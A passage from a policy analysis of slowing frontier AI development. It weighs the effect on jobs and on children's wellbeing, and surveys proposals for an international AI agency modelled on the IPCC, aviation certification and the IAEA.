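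| Time the decline takes | Layoffs | Newcomers not hired, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 180,000 | 120,000 |
| 5 years | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 years | 0 | 300,000 |

The two columns always add up to 300,000. Slower change moves the loss from people who hold the jobs to young people who would have been hired. That may still be an improvement, because a 50-year-old who loses a job may find that no other employer will pay for decades of experience, while a student who can see an occupation shrinking can train for another. A student who has just finished the wrong degree can't adapt so easily. The American payroll data look like the bottom row, with fewer hires and no extra dismissals, so slower change might not do much for the group that AI appears to have hurt most.

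In this example, spreading the decline over more years reduces layoffs, but delaying its start does not help in the same way. If employers wait a year and then eliminate the 300,000 jobs over three years, they still lay off 180,000 people, unless they use the warning to hire fewer people in the meantime. A pause that ended in a sudden jump in AI's abilities could make the decline faster and cause more layoffs.

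*Inefficient Automation* (2022), by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, models why firms might automate too fast. It starts from the fact that displaced workers need time to move into new work and can't borrow much against future earnings. A firm automates when the expected savings exceed the cost of the investment. But much of the gain to society arrives late, after the displaced workers have become productive elsewhere. Until then their incomes are low and money is worth more to them than it will be later, which the firm ignores. If the government cannot fully insure these workers, it can make society better off by slowing automation while they move into new work. This holds even if the government does not care about inequality, and Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation still brings sizeable gains when social insurance is generous.

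*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives a different reason to go slowly. In its model, a new technology makes each sector that adopts it more productive but may turn out to cause serious damage, and some sectors cannot easily stop using it. Society learns about the danger over time, so gradual adoption leaves fewer sectors stuck with the technology if it proves harmful. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because more is at stake before anyone knows whether it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman were concerned with misuse rather than unemployment, and their argument applies to jobs only if displacement is hard to reverse, for instance because firms stop training juniors and later have no experienced staff to promote.

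Both models concern how fast firms adopt a technology, which may depend on more than how fast the technology improves. Briggs found that companies have historically done much of their automating during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, was stable during expansions and dropped in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

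This pattern could undo much of the benefit of a slow transition. Suppose the 300,000 jobs disappear over ten years, but half of them, 150,000, go in one recession year. If 40,000 people leave that year anyway, employers lay off the other 110,000. Berger likewise expects change to take years or decades across the economy but to come quickly in some roles. Economy-wide averages would hide the effect on the workers hit hardest.

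### What a frontier limit would slow

Most proposed limits apply to building new models, but employers replace workers with AI they can already buy. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances in capability while deliberately preserving access to current, safe applications. Employers could continue to cut jobs under such a treaty even if frontier development stopped completely.

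The Danish survey shows that employers could have increased chatbot use considerably without a better model. In late 2024, 7% of workers in exposed occupations used chatbots every day if their employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 28% where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training. Part of this difference may be because workers who were keener on AI chose such workplaces.

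Some limits could even speed up the spread of AI, which is a problem for anyone who supports a slowdown to protect jobs. The cap that Larsen and Dean propose would shift computing power from research to serving customers. Existing AI would then probably become cheaper, giving employers more reason to use it in place of staff. Fist and Khan favour a shift towards applying current models, which could have the same effect.

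A slowdown's effect on jobs depends on how many of the threatened jobs existing models could replace. In the example industry, suppose a limit keeps out new models for the three years in which the 300,000 jobs would otherwise have been lost. If existing models can replace 120,000 workers, ordinary departures cover the loss and employers lay nobody off in those years. If existing models can replace 270,000, employers still lay off 150,000. The rest of the 300,000 jobs are at risk once the limit ends.

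Anthropic claims that, with the AI of mid-2026, a company of 100 could increasingly do the work of 1,000, which suggests that existing models could displace many people. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, think AI may be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, mostly because of models not yet built. If they are right, a strict and lasting limit on the frontier would protect a great many jobs. The case for slowing AI to protect jobs is therefore strongest for people who expect near-total automation soon, but most of them also fear losing control of AI, which is a stronger reason to slow it down.

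The milder limits would do little even then. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by up to five months. If the three-year decline in the example took five months longer, about 17,000 more people would leave voluntarily, and employers would lay off 163,000 people instead of 180,000. If the decline only started five months later, employers might still lay off 180,000. If the limit applied only to American companies, employers could switch to Chinese open-weight models as these improved.

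### Other ways to protect workers

Amodei lists alternatives in his June essay. One is wage insurance, which pays people some or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Others are tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants, and better systems for matching people to vacancies. Amodei would accept the inefficiency these cause because he expects gains from AI to offset it. If AI permanently reduces demand for labour, he thinks many people will need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income financed by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains.

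Wage insurance has an advantage over a frontier limit while forecasts disagree so much, because the government pays only if people lose income. A limit has costs from the day it begins, even if AI would not have displaced workers. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Tawil (2026) considers whether AI will hollow out jobs, gradually reshape them, or create new ones. He argues that governments can start acting without knowing which will happen. Policies that respond to what happens fit that advice better than a limit that assumes AI will hollow out jobs.

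A slowdown could be expensive. Briggs's forecast assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. If that rise comes evenly over ten years, American output is about $30 trillion a year, and a slowdown delays everything by a year, output would be about 1.5%, or $450 billion, lower in each of the ten years. The total is $4.5 trillion, or $300,000 for each of the 15 million workers who lose a job, before counting any delay to medical advances. In return, each of those workers would keep their job for one more year. Wage insurance of $20,000 a year for three years would cost $60,000 per worker, and the worker would receive the money. Limiting frontier AI without slowing the spread of existing AI would cost far less than $4.5 trillion, but it would also protect far fewer jobs.

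This comparison assumes that displaced workers find something else to do. Suppose instead that the 9% whom AI displaces and the 3% lost to slower hiring all stay out of work. The remaining workers each produce 15% more, but there are 12% fewer of them, and

1.15 × 0.88 ≈ 1.01

The economy gains only about 1%, so a year's delay costs less than a tenth as much. Income support would also have to continue indefinitely. A slowdown therefore looks best as a jobs policy if displacement is permanent, which Amodei considers a real possibility and Berger thinks unlikely.

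Money may also be a poor substitute for work. Amodei thinks finding meaning and agency ultimately matters more than income, and that policy cannot settle how people find them. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, wants governments to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that a tight job market also gives workers more options and better pay.

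Sperling's proposal could also help people who have never had a job. Wage insurance doesn't help a graduate with no previous wage to insure. Incentives to avoid layoffs could make it harder for that graduate to find work, because an employer that keeps more of its staff has fewer openings. If AI is mainly reducing the hiring of young people, as the payroll study suggests, subsidies for first jobs and grants for training would reach them more directly.

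Beraja and Zorzi's result still leaves a case for slowing automation alongside these policies, especially if the government cannot insure workers well. But they model a tax on automation, which affects any firm that replaces workers, whether it uses a new AI model or an old one. A government could introduce such a tax by itself. Amodei would like democracies to coordinate their employment policies, because job crises can spread across borders, but even that would not require an agreement with China or inspections of data centres.

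## Would a slowdown help young people's wellbeing?

Children's wellbeing became part of the debate over slowing AI development in 2026, when Tom Siegel called for a slowdown. Siegel founded Google's trust and safety team and now runs a research institute on children and AI at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit. Claims Journal's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026) reports his warning that the industry is repeating the mistakes of social media and may do children even greater harm. Three weeks after his call, in October, the American think tank Brookings published *As AI leaders call for slowdown, children need a voice* (2026), which argues that the AI debate is much more relevant to families with young children than it sounds.

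The measures he proposes would not limit frontier AI, though. He wants Anthropic and OpenAI to check users' ages more strictly, Google to let people turn off AI answers in its search engine, and independent testers to rate AI tools much as crash tests rate cars. Campaigners made similar requests before the June summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. According to AFP's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026), 95 young people from 19 countries asked world leaders to protect "our education, mental health and social well-being", and said that companies alone should not write the safeguards. In July, more than 100 organisations asked governments for ten measures, including proof that AI systems affecting children are safe before companies sell them. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* quotes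 Leanda Barrington-Leach, who runs the foundation, saying that children "aren't asking us to block AI innovation".

People who link children's wellbeing to the pace of AI make three claims: that chatbots harm children now, that more capable and persuasive models will harm them more, and that the prospect of a future dominated by AI already troubles young people. Each claim needs different evidence.

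### How children use chatbots

Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March and found that 86% use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. More than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety. The polling firm SSRS invited the children through their parents, which may have made some of them less frank.

Estimates of how many teenagers treat AI as a companion vary widely with the question asked. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion, a figure campaigners often repeat, and that 13% did so daily. But as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains, the survey's definition of a companion included general tools such as ChatGPT as well as apps built for friendship or romance. Pew Research Center's *How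 Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked the same age group about particular uses in autumn 2025 and found that only 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, while more than half had used one for schoolwork. Another survey, which AFP cites, found that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice.

The United States has about 21 million 13- to 17-year-olds, so even 12 per cent means that roughly 2.5 million of them have gone to a chatbot for emotional support.

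Much less is known about younger children. A guest on the Brookings podcast *AI and toddlers* described a survey of parents in which over half of three- to nine-year-olds encountered AI every day, and said there is "virtually no data" on what it does to them.

### Do chatbots harm children now?

The most serious evidence comes from individual deaths. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of heavily using Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of adults who form relationships with chatbots, mentions his death as one reason to find out which users come to harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April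 sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Court filings in such cases can show what a chatbot wrote to a child in distress, which may be enough to call the product defective, but they cannot show how chatbots affect teenagers in general. Among 2.5 million teenagers who seek emotional support, some would die by suicide in any year even without chatbots, and lawsuits do not include the children whom a chatbot dissuaded from self-harm.

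Some harmful behaviour has been company policy. Reuters revealed in 2025 that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Such a policy is objectionable even without a study of its effects. Digital Watch's *AI firms under scrutiny for exposing children to harmful content* reports that American attorneys general have asked 13 AI companies to strengthen their protection of minors.

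The longest study of effects on ordinary users is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The study covers users in general, not teenagers specifically. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using the service. Among the other 331, the number who described their chatbots at least partly as companions rose from 173 to 217.

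People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. To estimate the size of this route, one multiplies its two steps:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would therefore score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on wellbeing, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Adding the remaining association, which was not statistically significant, moves that person to about the 47th. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for wellbeing at the start, but they measured chatbot use, time with others and final wellbeing in the same survey, so the same pattern would appear if people became isolated during the year and then turned to a chatbot.

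Randomised trials avoid that problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one in which people either talked to Replika, a companion app meant for adults, or played word games every day for three weeks. The app had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the app. But the trial had only 183 participants, about 90 in each group, so researchers could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, many times larger than those Zhang and colleagues found.

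In a larger trial, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who chose to use the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, this finding, like one from a survey, cannot show that heavier use caused these outcomes.

Chatbots have probably contributed to serious harm in a small number of vulnerable children. Any average effect on wellbeing looks small and could be zero, but the evidence on averages comes mostly from adults. Good trials with teenagers may remain rare, because an ethics committee would be reluctant to assign a lonely 14-year-old to a companion app.

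### Would stronger models do more harm?

More capable chatbots could be harder to stop using. Companies already offer chatbots with voices, memory of earlier conversations and replies tailored to the user, and they are putting chatbots into toys. A child-development expert interviewed in *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) sees real promise in these toys but also a risk that they crowd out the human relationships children need most. Companies can build most of these products and features around models they already have.

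*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's training and instructions affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The study tested 19 models in conversations about politics with nearly 77,000 British adults. Larger models changed more minds, but training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions added up to 27%. If that holds for teenagers and for emotional topics, a limit on frontier development would not prevent a company from making an existing model much more manipulative.

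Newer models can also be safer. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o, the model in the Californian case. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it does not cover whether users become attached. Still, it is a reason to doubt that models simply become more harmful to children as they become more capable. A halt that kept children on older models would protect them only if developers kept fixing those models' faults.

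### The comparison with social media

Before the G7 summit, France's AI ambassador, Clara Chappaz, said "We can't wait 15 years again", referring to how long governments took to act on social media. Speakers at a Common Sense Media summit in October 2026 also drew on that experience, and one of them is quoted in the headline of Luscombe (2026), *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*. This comparison depends on the claim that social media damaged adolescents' mental health, which researchers still dispute.

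Depression and anxiety among teenagers rose in several countries from the early 2010s, when smartphones and social media spread. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the best-known case that these technologies caused much of the rise. Many other things changed in those years, including how readily teenagers report distress and how doctors record it.

Among individual teenagers, technology use is only weakly associated with wellbeing. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 young people and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Some of that correlation may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Other studies find benefits, such as support from online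 communities.

Facebook's early spread provides better evidence on cause. It opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not yet have it. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, they found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is decent evidence that an early form of social media harmed students somewhat. It doesn't establish how much today's apps harm 13-year-olds, or whether they explain the rise in depression since 2012. The small average effect could also hide serious harm to a minority of students.

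This uncertainty weakens Chappaz's argument less than Haidt's. If solid evidence takes 15 years and a whole generation grows up in the meantime, governments have reason to take precautions sooner. But the precautions governments eventually took against social media restricted who may use it. Australia and Indonesia have barred younger teenagers, and Canada and Britain are following. No government limited how fast companies could develop new social networks.

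The Facebook study also suggests that delay could help researchers measure the effects of new products, a use campaigners rarely mention. Researchers could identify Facebook's effects because some students received it later than others. If companies introduced new companion features to minors one region at a time, researchers could learn the effects in a year or two. That would require control over releases to children, however quickly the companies trained their next models.

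### Worry about the future

Some people are frightened by what AI may become, regardless of which AI tools they use today. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who stopped on her way home from the school run after reading posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction. The article is about parents, and there is less evidence about their children. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 41% of Americans aged 13 to 28 felt anxious about AI and 36% felt excited.

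When asked what worries them, young people tend to name more immediate problems. In a consultation of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries, which 5Rights helped to coordinate, the most common concern, at 68%, was algorithms that spread fake information. Young Canadians in a forum run by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy were most concerned about three issues, including emotional dependence and loss of critical thinking, and agreed that governments need to regulate chatbots. People who join consultations on AI policy may not be typical, and neither project measured whether worry about AI makes anyone ill.

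A credible international agreement might reassure young people that adults are dealing with the problem. It might equally alarm them, because governments would have to justify it by talking about catastrophe, which is what frightened the mother in Shammas's article. Young people would probably still worry about finding a first job, since employers could keep using the AI they already have.

### What young people would lose

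Children get some benefit from chatbots, which a restriction could take away. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports research in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, mainly because users felt heard. Some people also use chatbots to practice difficult conversations. A teenager with nobody to talk to may have no conversations at all without a chatbot.

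The evidence on learning is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of an AI tutor raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than they would normally gain in a year. Stronger pupils benefited most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy, an online learning service, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils made similar small gains with and without its AI tutor, which they seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. One possible reason is that students let the AI do the thinking, which Siegel calls cognitive offloading.

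How teachers use an AI tutor may matter more than how capable its model is. The gains in Sierra Leone came with a model that already exists, so a frontier limit would not remove them, though it might delay better tutors. *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools* proposes roughly a ban on AI in schools, which would remove those gains, arguing that these products threaten children's development and privacy. Winthrop, in *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach*, prefers to let schools adopt AI slowly and build on evidence from the field.

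### Which rules would reach the harm

No study has measured whether slower frontier development improves young people's wellbeing, so the argument that it would is an inference. The two deaths provide a rough check on that inference.

The boy in Florida began using Character.AI in April 2023, weeks after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The letter's threshold was GPT-4, and Character.AI's models were weaker, so the service would have continued even if every lab had complied. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and a six-month pause might have delayed it until about November, several months before the Californian teenager died. A permanent halt might have kept GPT-4o off the market, but GPT-4 could also hold long, intimate conversations. None of the waiting periods proposed in 2026 would stop a company from offering an existing chatbot to a child.

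Other measures act on the product itself.

| Measure | What changes for a 14-year-old | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier limit | Nothing at first; later chatbots improve more slowly | Leaves existing products alone |
| Age limit | Loses access to companion apps, or to chatbots generally | Children get round age checks; some lose useful help |
| Design duties | The chatbot must avoid sexual content, respond properly to distress and not encourage dependence | Regulators must define and test good behaviour |
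| Safety proof before release | New products arrive later, after testing | Tests may miss harm that builds up over months |
| Liability | Companies have a financial reason to prevent harm | Courts act after the harm, and cause is hard to prove |

Common Sense Media backs a ban on AI companions for minors, according to CHC, a children's mental health organisation. The breadth of the definition is again a problem, because if "companion" includes ChatGPT, a ban would also take away a tool that more than half of teenagers use for schoolwork or information. California's governor vetoed one such bill in October 2025 because he feared it would cut minors off from chatbots altogether. He signed a narrower law that requires operators of companion chatbots to adopt procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. Operators that fail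 to comply face lawsuits.

OpenAI opposes broad bans. "You can't do literacy by banning books", its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in Paris in June. Digital Watch's *OpenAI advocates for global action on youth AI safety* reports that the company instead favours access with safeguards and independent audits. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping young users, but the tutoring results partly support its argument. Unlike books, however, chatbots can adapt to keep a particular child engaged, and design duties would address that behaviour.

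Lawsuits seem to have changed products fairly quickly. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Californian parents sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025, while it faced several lawsuits and questions from regulators. Whether these changes made children safer is unknown.

A frontier limit could still help indirectly. Barrington-Leach blames a market that rewards companies for "speed, engagement and data extraction", and a company under less pressure to release its next model might spend longer testing it with children in mind. But companies would still compete for users and for the time those users spend with chatbots. They might compete harder under a cap that moves computing power from research to customers.

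Child safety may matter more to the politics of AI than to the decision about how fast to develop it. At the June summit, G7 leaders issued a non-binding call for safety by design and protective default settings for everyone under 18, and Asianet Newsable's *G7, India Demand Overhaul of Digital World for Children's Safety* (2026) reports that India, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea joined them. Barrington-Leach told AFP that child protection is the only subject on which the United States might accept an international text requiring oversight and rules. If she is right, governments could agree to have chatbots tested before children use them much sooner than they agree to slow AI development.

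## What an international AI agency would do

If governments agreed that companies must test chatbots before children use them, somebody would have to write the tests and check that every country applied them. International agencies already do similar work for aircraft and nuclear material. Since 2017, researchers, companies and, most recently, heads of government have proposed an international agency for AI.

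The proposals differ widely in what the agency could require others to do. It might gather evidence, set standards and certify those who meet them, inspect developers, or run its own research. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched four institutions to share this work: a commission of experts, a standards and monitoring organisation, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint safety project. The group included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. They thought existing bodies might fill some of these roles, and did not claim that their grouping was the best.

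### Agreeing on the evidence

Ho and colleagues propose a Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that would tell governments what experts agree on without recommending what to do. The IPCC has scientists assess published research but does none of its own. Governments then go through the summary of the scientists' report line by line. They can ask for different wording, but only if it is consistent with the full report.

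A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023 there was far less research on the dangers of advanced AI, and experts disagreed about basic matters such as whether it could cause human extinction. An AI commission would therefore be easier to politicise than the IPCC. Governments can push the IPCC's conclusions only so far because the science is established, whereas a government that wanted a reassuring report on AI could probably find respectable experts to write one. Drawing members from every region would make the commission more legitimate, but it could also make agreement harder.

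A commission has no power over developers, so it cannot slow them directly. It could still change what governments want, because a government that thinks disaster is unlikely has little reason to stop racing. But it would have to work quickly. The climate panel takes five to seven years to produce each full set of reports. Ho and colleagues thought that smaller, less formal panels might have to do this work for AI. The UN panel took about two months to publish its brief on the Hugging Face attack.

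### Setting standards and certifying states

Some of the earliest proposals were for a regulator. Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a single body to regulate all applications of AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, gave a fuller legal design for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which they had first proposed in 2018. They were concerned with problems such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and conflicting national rules, and did not propose to slow AI development.

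Erdélyi and Goldsmith's design depends on a distinction between hard and soft law. An international rule is hard law if it is precise and legally binding and gives a third party the authority to interpret and enforce it. A rule that is weaker in any of these respects is softer. They saw good reasons to want hard law for AI eventually. Violations would be difficult to detect, states would be tempted to cheat, and one country's policies would affect others. But states would not soon hand over decisions that affect national security, and nobody yet knew enough to write precise rules.

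Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore wanted the organisation to start small, in a neutral country, with few staff and no binding powers. It would issue guidelines and standards, and governments could strengthen it once they had learned more and agreed on more. Their precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a loose arrangement that grew into the World Trade Organization between 1947 and 1995. By 2020 several international bodies had begun work on AI policy, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith accepted that one of them could take on this role instead of a new organisation.

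An agency without binding powers needs another way to get states to follow its standards, and civil aviation offers one. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines. Other governments can then restrict airlines from countries that fall short. In August 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their agency would certify states, not companies or models. To qualify, a state would have to adopt rules that met the international standard and enforce them on its developers. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states specialised chips.

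The pressure to join depends on how much of the market the certified states control. Suppose a country exports $20 billion of AI products a year, and meeting the standards would cost its companies $5 billion. If certified states buy a share s of those exports, the country gains from joining when

s × 20 > 5, so s > 25%

A few small countries could not exert enough pressure, but a group that included the United States and the European Union probably could, and each new member would add to it. The scheme would work less well on China and the United States, the states that matter most. Both have enormous home markets, and a government that believes lax rules will help it win the AI race may accept losing some exports. Customs officers also cannot stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

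An advantage of certification is that each government supervises its own developers, so foreign inspectors need not enter company laboratories. But the agency would have to judge whether a government was being strict with a company it regarded as a national champion. Ho and colleagues describe a governance organisation that might rely on states to report on themselves, review national regulators, or eventually inspect large data centres. They expect more intrusive checks to be harder to agree on.

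Ho and colleagues doubt that standards can keep up with the technology. A new aviation standard usually takes about two years, and they noted in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated. They suggest that a small group of frontier states could deal with urgent risks first, but warn that countries left out at the start may be harder to recruit later.

### Inspecting developers

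OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a more powerful agency. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or resources, such as training compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. They hoped tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical.

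They expected companies to adopt some of the future agency's requirements voluntarily first, and individual countries to impose them later. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The agency would deal only with risks to human survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

The essay also suggested that leading developers could agree, with the agency's backing, to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. OpenAI did not propose a limit or a way to measure that growth. Suppose the agency had used METR's measure, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and allowed it to quadruple each year from March 2024. The limit would have risen from four minutes to 16 minutes in March 2025 and about an hour in March 2026. The actual figures on those dates were an hour and a half and twelve hours. Under the limit, developers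 would not have reached twelve hours until around the end of 2027.

A rule like this is difficult to enforce, because the agency would discover a violation only after the model existed. The agency could then forbid the company to use the model, but someone might still steal it. By contrast, inspectors could enforce a limit on training compute before a model is trained.

OpenAI wanted its proposed agency to make continued AI development safer, not to stop it. Altman and his co-authors argued that the benefits were too great to give up, that superintelligence was getting cheaper to build each year, and that preventing it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

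OpenAI's more recent proposals vary in how much power the agency would have. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that OpenAI supported a body led by the United States with China as a member. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on dangerous uses. The description does not mention inspectors. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) went further in *Built for broad benefit*, calling for an international organisation through which the world could act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In another policy statement, OpenAI promises to press for a shared way of deciding when and how development should slow or stop. OpenAI has therefore endorsed an agency that could slow its own work, but the June post also names an automated AI researcher as one of the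 company's three main goals.

### Doing research together

Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European states share machines that none of them would build alone. The project would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models to study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Individual companies may underfund this research because it benefits everyone.

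The project would need access to companies' models, but the companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold them. Anyone with full access could copy a model's parameters or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues point out that some research needs less access. Outsiders can design tests of a model's abilities through the interface customers use. They need the parameters to study its internal workings, but an older, less sensitive model may be good enough. A separate laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that develop new models, though joint appointments could reduce that loss.

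OpenAI mentioned a much bigger version of such an agency in 2023, in which major governments would set up a project that absorbed many of the existing efforts to build superintelligence. If all the leading developers joined, they would no longer be racing each other. The project would also concentrate the most powerful AI in one organisation, and its members would have to agree on who controlled it.

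The fourth institution Ho and colleagues propose, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or develop AI for countries that cannot afford their own, much as Gavi, the international vaccine partnership, negotiates bulk purchases for poor countries. It could offer access as a reward for joining a system of rules. But the most useful models may also be the most dangerous to share, and access does little for a country that lacks the electricity, training and businesses to use it. Ho and colleagues are unsure whether the money would do more good in other kinds of development aid.

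### How nuclear inspection works

The IAEA also began with an offer of technology. Governments created it in 1957 in response to high hopes for nuclear power and "deep fears" about it, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* (2023). Under its statute, the agency would help countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and check that they did not use this help to make weapons. Inspectors had authority only over projects that the agency assisted or that states chose to place under its supervision, so a country that built a reactor without the agency's help could keep them out.

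The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors much broader duties. It recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

Each of these states declares what material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration against their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. The basic calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

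missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find only 541 kg, 9 kg is missing, slightly more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. This method is less reliable in large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and inspectors can measure the flow only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

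If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conclude that a state has broken its obligations, the director general informs the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The board can call on the state to remedy the breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA itself can withdraw assistance but cannot force a state to comply.

Two cases show where this system is weak. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but each state decides whether to accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that their samples did not match the country's account of its plutonium, and the board reported this to the Security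 Council the following year. North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the IAEA model has already failed. Quartz calls the agency's record mixed, which seems fairer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections are only part of the reason, because many states relied on an ally's weapons and others found the bomb too expensive. But inspections allowed neighbours to give up weapons without simply trusting each other.

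### The Baruch Plan

The IAEA's limited powers partly result from the failure of an earlier, much stronger plan. In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of American officials and experts proposed an Atomic Development Authority. They believed that inspections alone could not keep countries from cheating, because the same plants can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The authority would therefore own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with the uranium mines. If inspectors found anyone else running such a plant, that alone would prove a violation.

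Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a version of this plan to the UN in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with states banning and destroying atomic weapons before discussing controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

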